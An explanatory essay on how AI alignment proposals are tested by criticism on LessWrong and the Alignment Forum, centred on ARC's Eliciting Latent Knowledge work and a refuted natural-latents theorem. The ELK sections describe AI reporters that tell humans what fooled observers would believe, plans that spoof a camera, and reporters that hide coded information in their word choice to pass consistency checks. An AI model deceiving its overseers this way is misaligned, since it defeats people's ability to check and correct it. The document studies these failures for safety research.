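# How alignment proposals are tested by public criticism, and which formats settle the disputes

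## What alignment proposals are and where they are criticised

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and reward the outputs that evaluators prefer, instead of writing out the systems' behaviour rule by rule. This makes alignment difficult because a system can learn to win the evaluators' approval without doing what they wanted. For example, an evaluator who cannot tell a correct proof from a persuasive but wrong one will reward both. As systems become more capable, people can check less of their work, and their errors can do more harm.

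An alignment proposal is a method, design or research plan for closing that gap. Researchers publish many of them on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where other researchers criticise them, mostly without journal or conference peer review. Some of the resulting disputes end in an answer that author and critics both accept, but many stop without one.

An alignment proposal has a goal, a mechanism, assumptions and a claim of success. In debate, a method that researchers at OpenAI put forward in 2018, the goal is to get truthful answers from a system that knows more than the person asking. The mechanism is a contest in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The assumptions are that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that the judge can follow the exchange well enough to notice. The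 claim of success is that honest arguments will win, so the judge can rely on the result even for questions far beyond the judge's own knowledge. A critic can dispute any of these parts, and it matters which, because someone who thinks truthful answers are the wrong goal will not care how well the judges perform.

### Three kinds of claim

A formal claim is one that a proof or a calculation can confirm or refute. The debate proposal included a formal claim that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that almost certainly includes many the judge could never solve alone. Anyone with the training can check the proof line by line, and a single case where the assumptions hold but the conclusion is false would refute the claim.

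An empirical claim is one that an experiment could support or refute today. For example, one could claim that people who judge a debate between two current models answer more questions correctly than people who consult a single model. A team can test this by recruiting judges, choosing questions with known answers and counting the correct answers in each group. Critics would have much less room to dispute the count than to dispute how far the result applies to other models, questions and judges.

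A conceptual claim is one that rests on argument because neither a proof nor a present experiment can decide it. One example is the claim that honest debaters will keep their advantage once debaters outclass every human judge in every subject. The theorem and experiments on current models are both relevant to this claim, but the theorem assumes perfect play, which trained models may never reach, and the experiments show only how current models behave.

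Some conceptual claims become empirical when stronger models make new experiments possible. Most proposals also mix different kinds of claims, which can lead an author and a critic to argue about different things. For example, the author may defend a theorem while the critic doubts that it describes anything people will build.

### How criticism reaches an author

Criticism often begins before publication, when authors circulate a draft as a shared document and colleagues write objections in the margin. These can be the most detailed comments a proposal gets, because colleagues know what the author already believes and can skip the background. The comments are not public, so later critics cannot tell which objections the author has already considered.

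Public criticism of alignment proposals appears in the comments under posts, though a critic with a long objection may write a separate post. LessWrong is a discussion site for people interested in reasoning well, and anyone can open an account. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site that the same team runs on the same database, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. In 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team's guide to the Forum, put its membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. To become a member, even someone who works on alignment for a living needs several members to be excited about their work. Everyone else submits to a queue, and the moderators promise to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. In the meantime, the submission is on LessWrong, where anyone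 can reply to it.

Votes help decide how many people see a proposal and the criticism of it. According to *LessWrong FAQ*, an upvote means "I want to see more of this", and votes add up to a karma score for each post, comment and user. Votes from users with more karma count for more. The front page ranks posts by a mix of karma and age, so a post sinks as it ages, and a critic who takes a month to work through a proof will find fewer readers than one who answers the same afternoon.

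Karma in this sense mixes up whether a comment is worth reading with whether it is right. LessWrong tried a new voting system in *Open Thread—Jan 2022*, and by June of that year every new comment thread had a second vote for agreement and disagreement. A reader can now push an objection up the page while marking it as wrong. However, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site with the same system, *Overall karma vs agreement karma* reported a strong relationship between the two scores. Readers may upvote what they already believe, or good comments may also tend to be correct; the correlation is consistent with both. Either way, an agreement score is a poll of whoever happened to read the thread, with extra weight for popular users, and doesn't test whether the comment is right.

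Authors also have some power over their critics. A user with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban people from commenting there. The threshold is 50 for posts that are not on the front page. The moderators encourage authors to state a moderation policy and keep to it. Even so, a lack of objections in a thread is weaker evidence for a proposal than it seems, because the author may have deleted comments or banned critics.

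### From a mailing list to the forums

People argued about AI risk in public, on sites they ran themselves, before the field had a place in universities. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the transformation of humanity by technology, to 6 February 2000. The list belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started in July that year. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. *History of Less Wrong* recounts that Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4.

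Activity on LessWrong fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, and the site had nearly died when a team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched it in 2017 on new software, with its first full-time developers, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The Alignment Forum followed in 2018. In its first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. That averages four or five comments per post, and since popular posts attract far more, many others must have had almost none.

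The Forum's founders chose this form because, although a journal or conference might once have been the best way to build up a young field, they thought a forum had the advantages of immediate publication and of letting many readers rate quality, which they called "peer review", in quotation marks. Speed is also the reason researchers give most readily. In late 2025 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time for work on the newest models. Machine-learning researchers in general also post preprints, papers that have not yet passed review, and Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. The review they skip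 is not always worth waiting for, either. Reviewing is unpaid and hard, and enough reviewers used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, one of the main conferences, issued a statement condemning the practice.

Safety researchers outside academia also give less flattering reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that they tend to say that they already work with the people they want to talk to, that they do not know how to write such papers, or that they are busy and do not want to. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* doubted that much is lost, replying that academics do read blog posts, that many peer-reviewed papers come with one, and that researchers should write both a technical version and an accessible one.

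That reply addresses who can read the work, but not who checks it. On that point, the first answer on Krueger's list is the troubling one, because people who already work together tend to share assumptions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the field, treats web forums as one of four places where a single community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge sustains itself. If that description is right, a proposal can receive many friendly comments without any reader doubting its premises. Some researchers have now announced an Alignment Journal with paid reviewers, partly to bring in people from neighbouring disciplines.

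### Schneier's law

Cryptographers learned long ago why an author's own checking is not enough. In an October 1998 memo to amateur cipher designers, published in *Crypto-Gram*, the cipher designer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer alive, can create "an algorithm that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998). Creating one that nobody else can break after years of trying is hard, and the only way to show that you have done it is to let the best cryptographers try for years. The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, but the observation is much older. *Schneier's Law* quotes Charles Babbage remarking in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with ciphers feels sure of being able to build an unbreakable one. According to Schneier, people make the mistake of counting their failure to break their own system as evidence that it is secure.

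A designer's failure to break their own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure, because they look for attacks with the same ideas that went into the design. The attacks they could think of have already shaped the cipher, so any that remain are ones they missed. Ordinary testing does not find these either. *Security in the Real World*, an essay on Schneier's website, gives the example of an encryption product. A user can watch it encrypt and decrypt a file correctly without knowing whether it is secure, since security depends on what a malicious opponent will do.

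Fixing flaws as they turn up helps less than one would hope. Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to a cryptographer, patching it each time the cryptographer broke it. After several rounds, the cryptographer set out three envelopes, each containing an attack on the cipher, and told the amateur to take one and come back only after finding the other two attacks, which the amateur never did. In a later essay, *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), Schneier compares such a designer to an engineer whose first three bridges fell down and whose fourth has stood for a month.

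Much of this carries over to alignment. A proposal's author has usually dealt with every failure that came to mind, but a capable AI system under training may find others, even without malice. The alignment critic's job is harder, though. Someone who breaks a cipher can prove it by producing the secret message, and formal claims allow a similar demonstration. A critic of a conceptual claim has only an argument, which the author may find weak. Researchers also disagree about whether judging a proposal is easier than writing one.

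The other difference is the number of critics. Schneier's team spent more than 1,000 hours analysing Twofish, its entry in the US government's contest for a new encryption standard, and also found attacks on two rival entries. The contest gave fifteen teams a reason to break each other's work. Outside such contests, Schneier admitted, cryptographers look at designs that are by known people, in wide use or in the academic literature, and ignore ciphers that strangers post to newsgroups. Most alignment proposals are in the same position as those newsgroup ciphers, so a lack of criticism doesn't show that they would survive it.

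### When a dispute counts as settled

A dispute is settled when the author and the critics publicly accept the same answer, or when a test that both sides had accepted produces one. The second condition covers cases where an author agrees to an experiment, the result goes against them, and they say nothing. The settled answer may still be wrong, since both sides can agree on a mistake.

Many disputes end with a narrower claim, a partial concession, an abandoned proposal or silence. For example, a critic may show that judges in a debate go wrong when an argument has thousands of steps. The author may then claim only that debate works for arguments short enough to check. If the critic accepts this, the dispute is settled, but the original ambition is gone. The author may instead concede that the judges' instructions were bad but keep the original claim, or drop the proposal and move to another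 project without saying whether the objection was the reason. Sometimes both sides stop replying, each perhaps convinced that the other had run out of answers. Someone who reads the thread two years later can hardly tell whether the last person to reply won the argument.

Comparing comment threads with formats such as paid reviews or joint experiments requires measures that apply to all of them. One is the time from the first public objection to an answer. This is easy to measure on forums, which date every comment, but only for disputes that got an answer. A format that answers easy questions quickly and leaves hard ones unanswered will therefore look fast.

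The expert time and money spent on criticism are harder to establish. Paid reviews are invoiced, but nobody records the hours people spend on comment threads, so it is easy to overlook that a thread may have taken weeks of several specialists' time.

The last measure is whether the author changed the claim by correcting the post, withdrawing it, or publishing a version with a different claim. Votes and thanks to the critic do not count. Authors also give way to popular or persistent opponents, so a change does not prove that the critic was right and has to be read alongside the objection that prompted it.

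## Stating a proposal so that it can be shown to fail

Suppose an author writes that a new training method will make AI systems more honest, and a critic describes a system that would still lie after it. The author can reply that the system would have lied more without the training, that nobody would build such a system, or that the method was never meant for lies of that kind. Any of these replies may be fair, but an author who chooses among them only after hearing the objection can always find one that works, so no objection can count against the method. To make the claim testable, the author has to write down beforehand what the method assumes, which systems and questions it covers, and what result would show that it failed.

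In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which tried to state proposals for one problem so that they could be shown to fail. The problem, which researchers usually call ELK, is how to make an AI system tell people what it has worked out about the world when they cannot check the answer. The report goes through its own attempts at a solution and, for each one, gives a case in which it fails.

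### The vault and the diamond

The report's example is a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a neural network called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

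People rate the video, not the room, so they can't distinguish a plan that stops a thief from one that lets the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Both plans end in a video of a diamond on its pedestal. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools those too. However, the predictor could hardly forecast what the camera will show after the picture goes up unless its calculations somewhere reflected the picture. Information like this, which the network uses but does not output, is the latent knowledge.

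ARC proposes attaching a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train it on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer, then hope it stays accurate in scenarios people cannot follow.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it in words. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. People are right about the training scenarios, so both reporters give the same answers there. If the diamond is gone but the video makes people think it is safe, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it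 is safe. If a person mislabels a training scenario, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

### What ARC counted as failure

ARC required a system with a reporter to run about as fast as the original, predict about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train. Within those limits, the reporter must never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

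To show that a proposal fails, a critic must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the model has the information to know this. Borderline cases do not count. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. But if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, people could disagree about whether the original is still there, so ARC would not count a wrong answer against the reporter. Excluding borderline cases made the standard easier to meet, but it also meant that an author could not excuse a failure by calling the question unclear.

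The weak point is that Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knows" and accepted human judgment as the final arbiter. They argued that the definition could wait, because every strategy so far failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the word meant. That is enough to refute a strategy but not to confirm one, since anyone who announced a solution would have to say what the reporter was supposed to reveal.

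### Builder and breaker

ARC's researchers work on the problem by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might go wrong, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can respond that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that the training would favour the good reporter. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story.

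Most of the breaker's stories use a simple picture in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of facts joined by arrows that show which facts affect which others, with a probability for each. In this picture, people also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs contains different facts. A person's net might have one entry for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has an entry for what is at each point in space.

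The first strategy was to train on easy scenarios and hope that the model generalizes to hard ones. The human simulator is a counterexample. The breaker only has to show that nothing in the training prevents a human simulator, not that training would produce one.

The builder then has a trusted person supply the answers. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and afterwards records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the scenario wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

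The breaker answers with a better imitator that checks for all hundred weaknesses as a tireless person might. It catches anything a human operator could have done, so it scores as well as the direct translator throughout training. It fails later, when the AI exploits something no person understands, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. Operators cannot deliberately include such examples in the training data because they do not know of any.

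One possible solution is for AI assistants to teach the operators more science until they understand every fact the predictor uses. ARC's counterexample depends on the cost limit. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may be much cheaper than training one that can also explain to people why they fold that way. If so, a developer who stays within the limit will have a predictor that uses facts nobody has explained to the operators. Without an agreed limit, the builder could have accepted the extra cost and kept the proposal.

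Since better data did not solve the problem, the builder adds a penalty for complexity. A human simulator must model how people think, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. If training favours the simpler of two reporters with equal scores, it ought to favour the translator. The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose it represents the room as physical fields. To say how many people are there, the translator must get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from there to solid objects and people. The human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor grows, because it only has to model human thinking. Eventually the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty then favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the physics is not realistic, but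 thought that other mismatches could have the same effect.

A penalty on computing time was harder to defeat. The predictor has already done the hard reasoning, so a translator might look up the result, while a simulator has to reason from the beginning. To defeat this proposal, the breaker has to assume that the training questions never require hard reasoning from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would find a clever set of questions that require it, and left this as an open line of research.

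These disputes ended quickly, and the builder could see from each counterexample what to fix next. But ARC's own researchers played both parts, and it is easier to concede a point to a colleague in an exercise than to a stranger who has attacked your published work.

### The 2022 contest

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to be builders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that could handle all the counterexamples published so far. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. An entry could therefore win money without solving ELK if it forced ARC to find a new counterexample.

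ARC listed nine features of the hard cases that entries had to handle. For example, translation can be arbitrarily complicated, and some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever discover. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle. Most of the money went to people who made proposals, whereas bounties in some other sciences go to people who find errors in published work.

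The contest drew 197 proposals. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how often entrants came up with the same ones.

The contest used entrants' time as well as prize money. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board and so could not collect a prize, estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would otherwise have won $15,000. If other entrants spent 20 hours each, they spent about 4,000 hours in total, most of them unpaid. But the contest did reach people outside the usual community, including a winner who had been on LessWrong for about a month.

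About half of the winners proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers about the room ought to be more useful for this than the beliefs of a person who has been fooled. In the simplest versions, a bad reporter can hide information for the second system in its choice of words. ARC thought this loophole was almost always available and gave these entries only honourable mentions.

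Better versions discarded the wording of the reporter's answers and checked the answers for consistency. To defeat these versions, the breaker had to assume that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, are unconnected to everything else people can check. A reporter could then invent answers about those facts and use them as a code. Leaving out questions about the moon would fix that example, but the video can also leave open whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC considered the breaker's assumption a substantial extra one, so these entries won prizes.

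The other winners also removed one way of failing and left another:

| Training strategy | Case that still defeats it |
|---|---|
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal states are similar | Small changes in the internal state stand for large changes in the world |
| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | It takes fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true |
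| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compression keeps a simulated person's beliefs and discards the rest |
| Change the predictor's state to alter one answer, then check whether the other answers make sense | The change works as a code that tells the reporter which fictional story to keep consistent |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor starts to use a new way of predicting, for which simulating people is simpler than translating |

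These cases are not equally strong. ARC was unsure whether the case against compression would be computationally feasible, and thought that compression did make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and paid winners $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run. The ELK contest offered far more money, in a field that had grown, so the difference in entry numbers is weak evidence about the value of a precise question. The contests differed more clearly in what entrants learned. An author who wins a prize for good work learns that the judges liked it, while an ELK entrant could look up the case that defeated their family of strategies and try to address it. ARC warned,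 however, that failing to win was not a consistent sign of an idea's value.

### Where the work stands in 2026

In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By April 2022 Mark Xu, a co-author of the report, put the chance of a full solution at about one in three. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Xu's assessment that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. It is hard to say whether the forecast of major progress came true, because ARC had defined "major progress" much less carefully than it had defined failure for a reporter.

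The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the strategies in the report. It next worked on how to reason about quantities that seem unrelated when nobody has proved that they are, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. Its newer plan is to explain why a network behaves as it does, and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. If the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond for the usual reason, the diamond is probably there. If the forecast has some other cause, the system should raise an alarm, even if nobody understands what happened.

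Researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) agenda, ARC's current goal is to predict a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random samples. ARC conjectures that this is always possible. It has been working on simple networks with random settings, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the research. ARC now reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of estimation problems.

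The worst case is still the target in 2026, but the immediate problem is several steps removed from the vault example. Failure is also easier to show publicly, because critics can test whether a method matches the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation without having to decide what a model "knows".

### The worst-case standard

ARC rejects a strategy if it fails in any possible case, however unlikely. Christiano had explained this standard in *My research methodology* (2021). It rules out a method as soon as someone can tell a plausible story in which the method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or in which it costs too much to compete with ordinary training. This lets researchers go through many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build one, and consider systems more capable than any they could experiment on.

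The stories used as objections can fail too. Christiano once objected to a method by imagining an AI that simulated the world at the level of atoms. Such an AI turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a weaker version of the objection still worked, in which the AI used high-level shortcuts for some things and an unfamiliar model for the rest.

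The standard can reject methods that would work. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the simplest strategy would produce an honest reporter, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer questions, but they rejected the strategy because it might not. A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work. A developer choosing between methods for next year's system needs to know how likely each is to fail, and the game does not estimate that.

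ARC's main reply is that a method that works on today's systems may break soon after they overtake people, leaving too little time to find another. To the complaint that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, Christiano answered that they will probably do something similar at least some of the time. A method that cannot handle simple reasoning is unlikely to do better with messy reasoning, and he had not seen a proposal that relied on reasoning being messy. He did not want everyone to work this way, however. *My research methodology* gives about a 50% chance that theory will produce no big insights and that experiments are all that matters.

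I find no conflict between this reply and continuing to use a method that has failed the test.

 Christiano and colleagues themselves expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had defeated.

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked when a failure story is convincing enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is basically plausible until someone shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, who may have no way to meet it. In the round about AI assistants, for example, the builder can ask whether people could learn some fact by doing a particular experiment. Christiano and colleagues admitted that a breaker could answer "no" every time, and that it was unclear how the builder would expose a contradiction.

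In the contest, ARC wrote the rules, supplied the counterexamples, decided which entries needed new ones, and paid the winners. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. ARC defends the game by saying that players can make any strategy or counterexample more precise when they need to, so they rarely disagree about who has won. It also published the counterexamples, so anyone could check them. But entrants who thought a counterexample was impossible could appeal only to the people who had written it. By entering, they accepted ARC's decision about the prize money, but they didn't have to accept its judgment of whether their idea works.

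Other critics doubted that ARC had chosen the right problem. The Astral Codex Ten essay quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI systems to become much more capable in a sudden jump, and not necessarily through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that developers use to train networks. A system's concepts could then change so much that the reporter could no longer interpret them. ARC's game cannot settle this objection because it assumes a predictor trained by gradient descent. But because ARC had stated that assumption, Soares and ARC could see that they disagreed about how AI will develop, not about whether a particular counterexample worked.

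### Stating one entry before posting it

ARC advised entrants to describe a strategy precisely enough that a reader could implement it without guessing what they meant. It also advised those who proposed a penalty to find at least one concrete case, with all nine difficult features, in which the penalty favoured the direct translator. A precise description is not enough if it removes the difficulty. In *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, an entrant reduced the vault to a few true-or-false variables, including a "Secret" that is true when the diamond is a fake. This model is easy to reason about, but it labels the crucial fact, whereas in ARC's hard cases nobody knows where in the predictor to find that fact.

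Sam Marks's entry, which won $20,000, is a better one to practise on. In one scenario, a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing odd. The room has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Marks's strategy was to penalise reporters for such jumps. The simplest version compares scenarios in which the predictor's internal states are close together.

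Before posting this proposal, an author could state that the aim is a reporter that reports where the diamond is whenever the predictor has that information. The method would cover only questions whose answers change gradually as the world changes, such as where an object is. It would assume that when two internal states are close, by a measure the author specifies, the scenes they represent are also close. The author would limit the extra computation, perhaps to a tenth of the computation used to train the predictor. The proposal would fail if someone described a predictor that met the assumption but for which the penalty still favoured a human simulator.

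ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a direct translator's answers would change more abruptly than a human simulator's. This was decisive in the contest because entrants could not assume anything convenient about how the predictor stores information. If the proposal states its assumption explicitly, the example no longer refutes it, because this predictor does not meet the assumption, but the example is still a reason to doubt that real predictors will meet it.

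The author can then keep the assumption and test it on existing networks, by measuring whether small changes in their internal states correspond to small changes in the scenes they represent. Alternatively, the author can aim for ARC's standard and train the predictor to store information in a more continuous form. ARC had already objected to this second approach because a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later, and ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

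## Looking for a counterexample to a formal claim

ELK asks how to train a translator from an AI system's concepts into human ones. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, study the earlier question of when such a translation must exist. Their answers are theorems, which a critic can refute with a single counterexample. In October 2025, two critics found a counterexample to a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell were using as a foundation for their later work.

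Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a formula as a goal for safe AI and later announced that it would reward an AI for ruining the world. Anyone can check the error with a few lines of arithmetic, but it took more than a year to come to light.

### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. For example, the observations could be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas, and Alice's latent variable could be the temperature. Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion reveal nothing more about those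 in the other, a property Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. She can also work out the temperature from either portion alone, a property they call redundancy. A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent.

If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's has at least the mediation property, then Bob's determines Alice's. Bob's variable must capture all the information the two portions share. That includes the temperature, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate the temperature, even if Bob's concept has no human name.

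Natural latents are also the only ones that give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use the complete state of either portion as his latent variable, since each trivially has the mediation property. For Alice's variable to follow from either choice, each portion must determine it, which is the redundancy property. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so a developer would still have to find Bob's variable inside a neural network.

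In practice both properties hold only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a probability distribution Q does as a stand-in for the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over every possible outcome x. If a coin is fair but someone believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time but someone believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.37, so the order of P and Q matters. The divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen. The error on mediation or redundancy is the divergence from the true distribution to a version of it in which that property holds exactly.

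Redundancy comes in a strict (deterministic) and a loose (stochastic) form. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), in which "∃" means "there exists", illustrated the difference with two signs of temperature: a mirror that may fog up and skin that may have goose pimples. Someone who has seen either sign learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other. But neither sign gives the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic one would be a cruder variable that an observer could read off from either sign, such as whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror. Another reader pointed out that this works only if both signs change at about the same temperature.

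Deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees than stochastic ones, but fewer things seem to qualify. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors perhaps two or three times as large. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves, posted a proof on 22 August and closed the bounty. They then rewrote an earlier paper around deterministic latents, believing this lost no generality.

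### The faulty step

The August proof relied on a method that Wentworth and Lorell had described shortly before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The method takes a latent variable that is approximately redundant across two observations, discards its value, and draws a new one at random, using only the probabilities that the second observation implies. The new variable satisfies one half of the redundancy condition perfectly, because the draw doesn't use the first observation. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that its error on the other half is at most nine times the original error.

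Their proof first reduced the problem to the case of tiny errors. They kept the latent variable with probability z and otherwise replaced it with a blank that carries no information. This multiplies every error by z, so the ratios between errors stay the same, and a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for all errors.

For tiny errors, the proof replaced the KL divergence with twice the sum of (√Q − √P)² over all outcomes, which is easier to handle. This is a squared Euclidean distance, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of the steps taken to get from one to the other. The proof got from the resampled distribution to its target in three steps, each at most √ε long in suitable units, where ε is the original error. The total distance is therefore at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

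The replacement is an approximation that keeps only the first terms of a series in powers of (√q − √p)/√p, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same outcome. Dropping the later terms is safe if the ratio of p to q is close to 1. The shrinking step makes both probabilities small, but it does not bring their ratio any closer to 1.

If p = 0.01 and q = 0.04, shrinking them gives 0.01z and 0.04z, whose square roots are 0.1√z and 0.2√z. The difference between the roots is 0.1√z, and dividing it by 0.1√z gives 1. The cube of this ratio is also 1, however small z is. The first term that the proof drops is a third of this cube, so it never becomes negligible.

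For a variable with two outcomes, the true divergence at z = 1 is 0.0166 and the approximation gives 0.0205. At z = 0.01 they are 0.000161 and 0.000200. The approximation stays about 24% too high however small the errors become. An overestimate of that size would not break a bound with a factor of nine. But if q is a millionth of p, the true divergence is more than six times the approximation when z is small, and that ratio grows without limit as q shrinks further.

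### How two readers found it

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. Just before they started, Wentworth and Lorell published their proof, so Gillen and Harwood decided to work through it for practice and then tighten the bound. They spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding the flaw, and several more days confirming it (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). In mid-October, about eight weeks after the proof appeared, Gillen posted a comment that identified the step that failed and linked to a distribution whose error grew by a factor of more than ten, where the theorem allowed at most nine.

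They found the counterexample before they found the faulty step in the proof. They were calculating how large the ratio of errors could get, to support a tighter bound, and some ratios came out above the limit. Gillen was certain that the computer was at fault and spent a full day looking for the bug, because they had checked every step of the proof and were confident in it. The suspicion was reasonable because nearly all of the probability in these cases sits on one outcome, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen significant digits, so it can lose the tiny probabilities that matter. They settled the question with sympy, a program that can calculate to any number of digits the user chooses. Sympy had a bug that sometimes dropped digits without warning, and they later switched to Mathematica.

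Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had also found numerical counterexamples of this kind and had thought they were "just numerical error". They had the refutation before any critic did but dismissed it because they trusted the proof. Schneier's warning about designers who test their own ciphers applies here, although Wentworth and Lorell's own tests did find the flaw.

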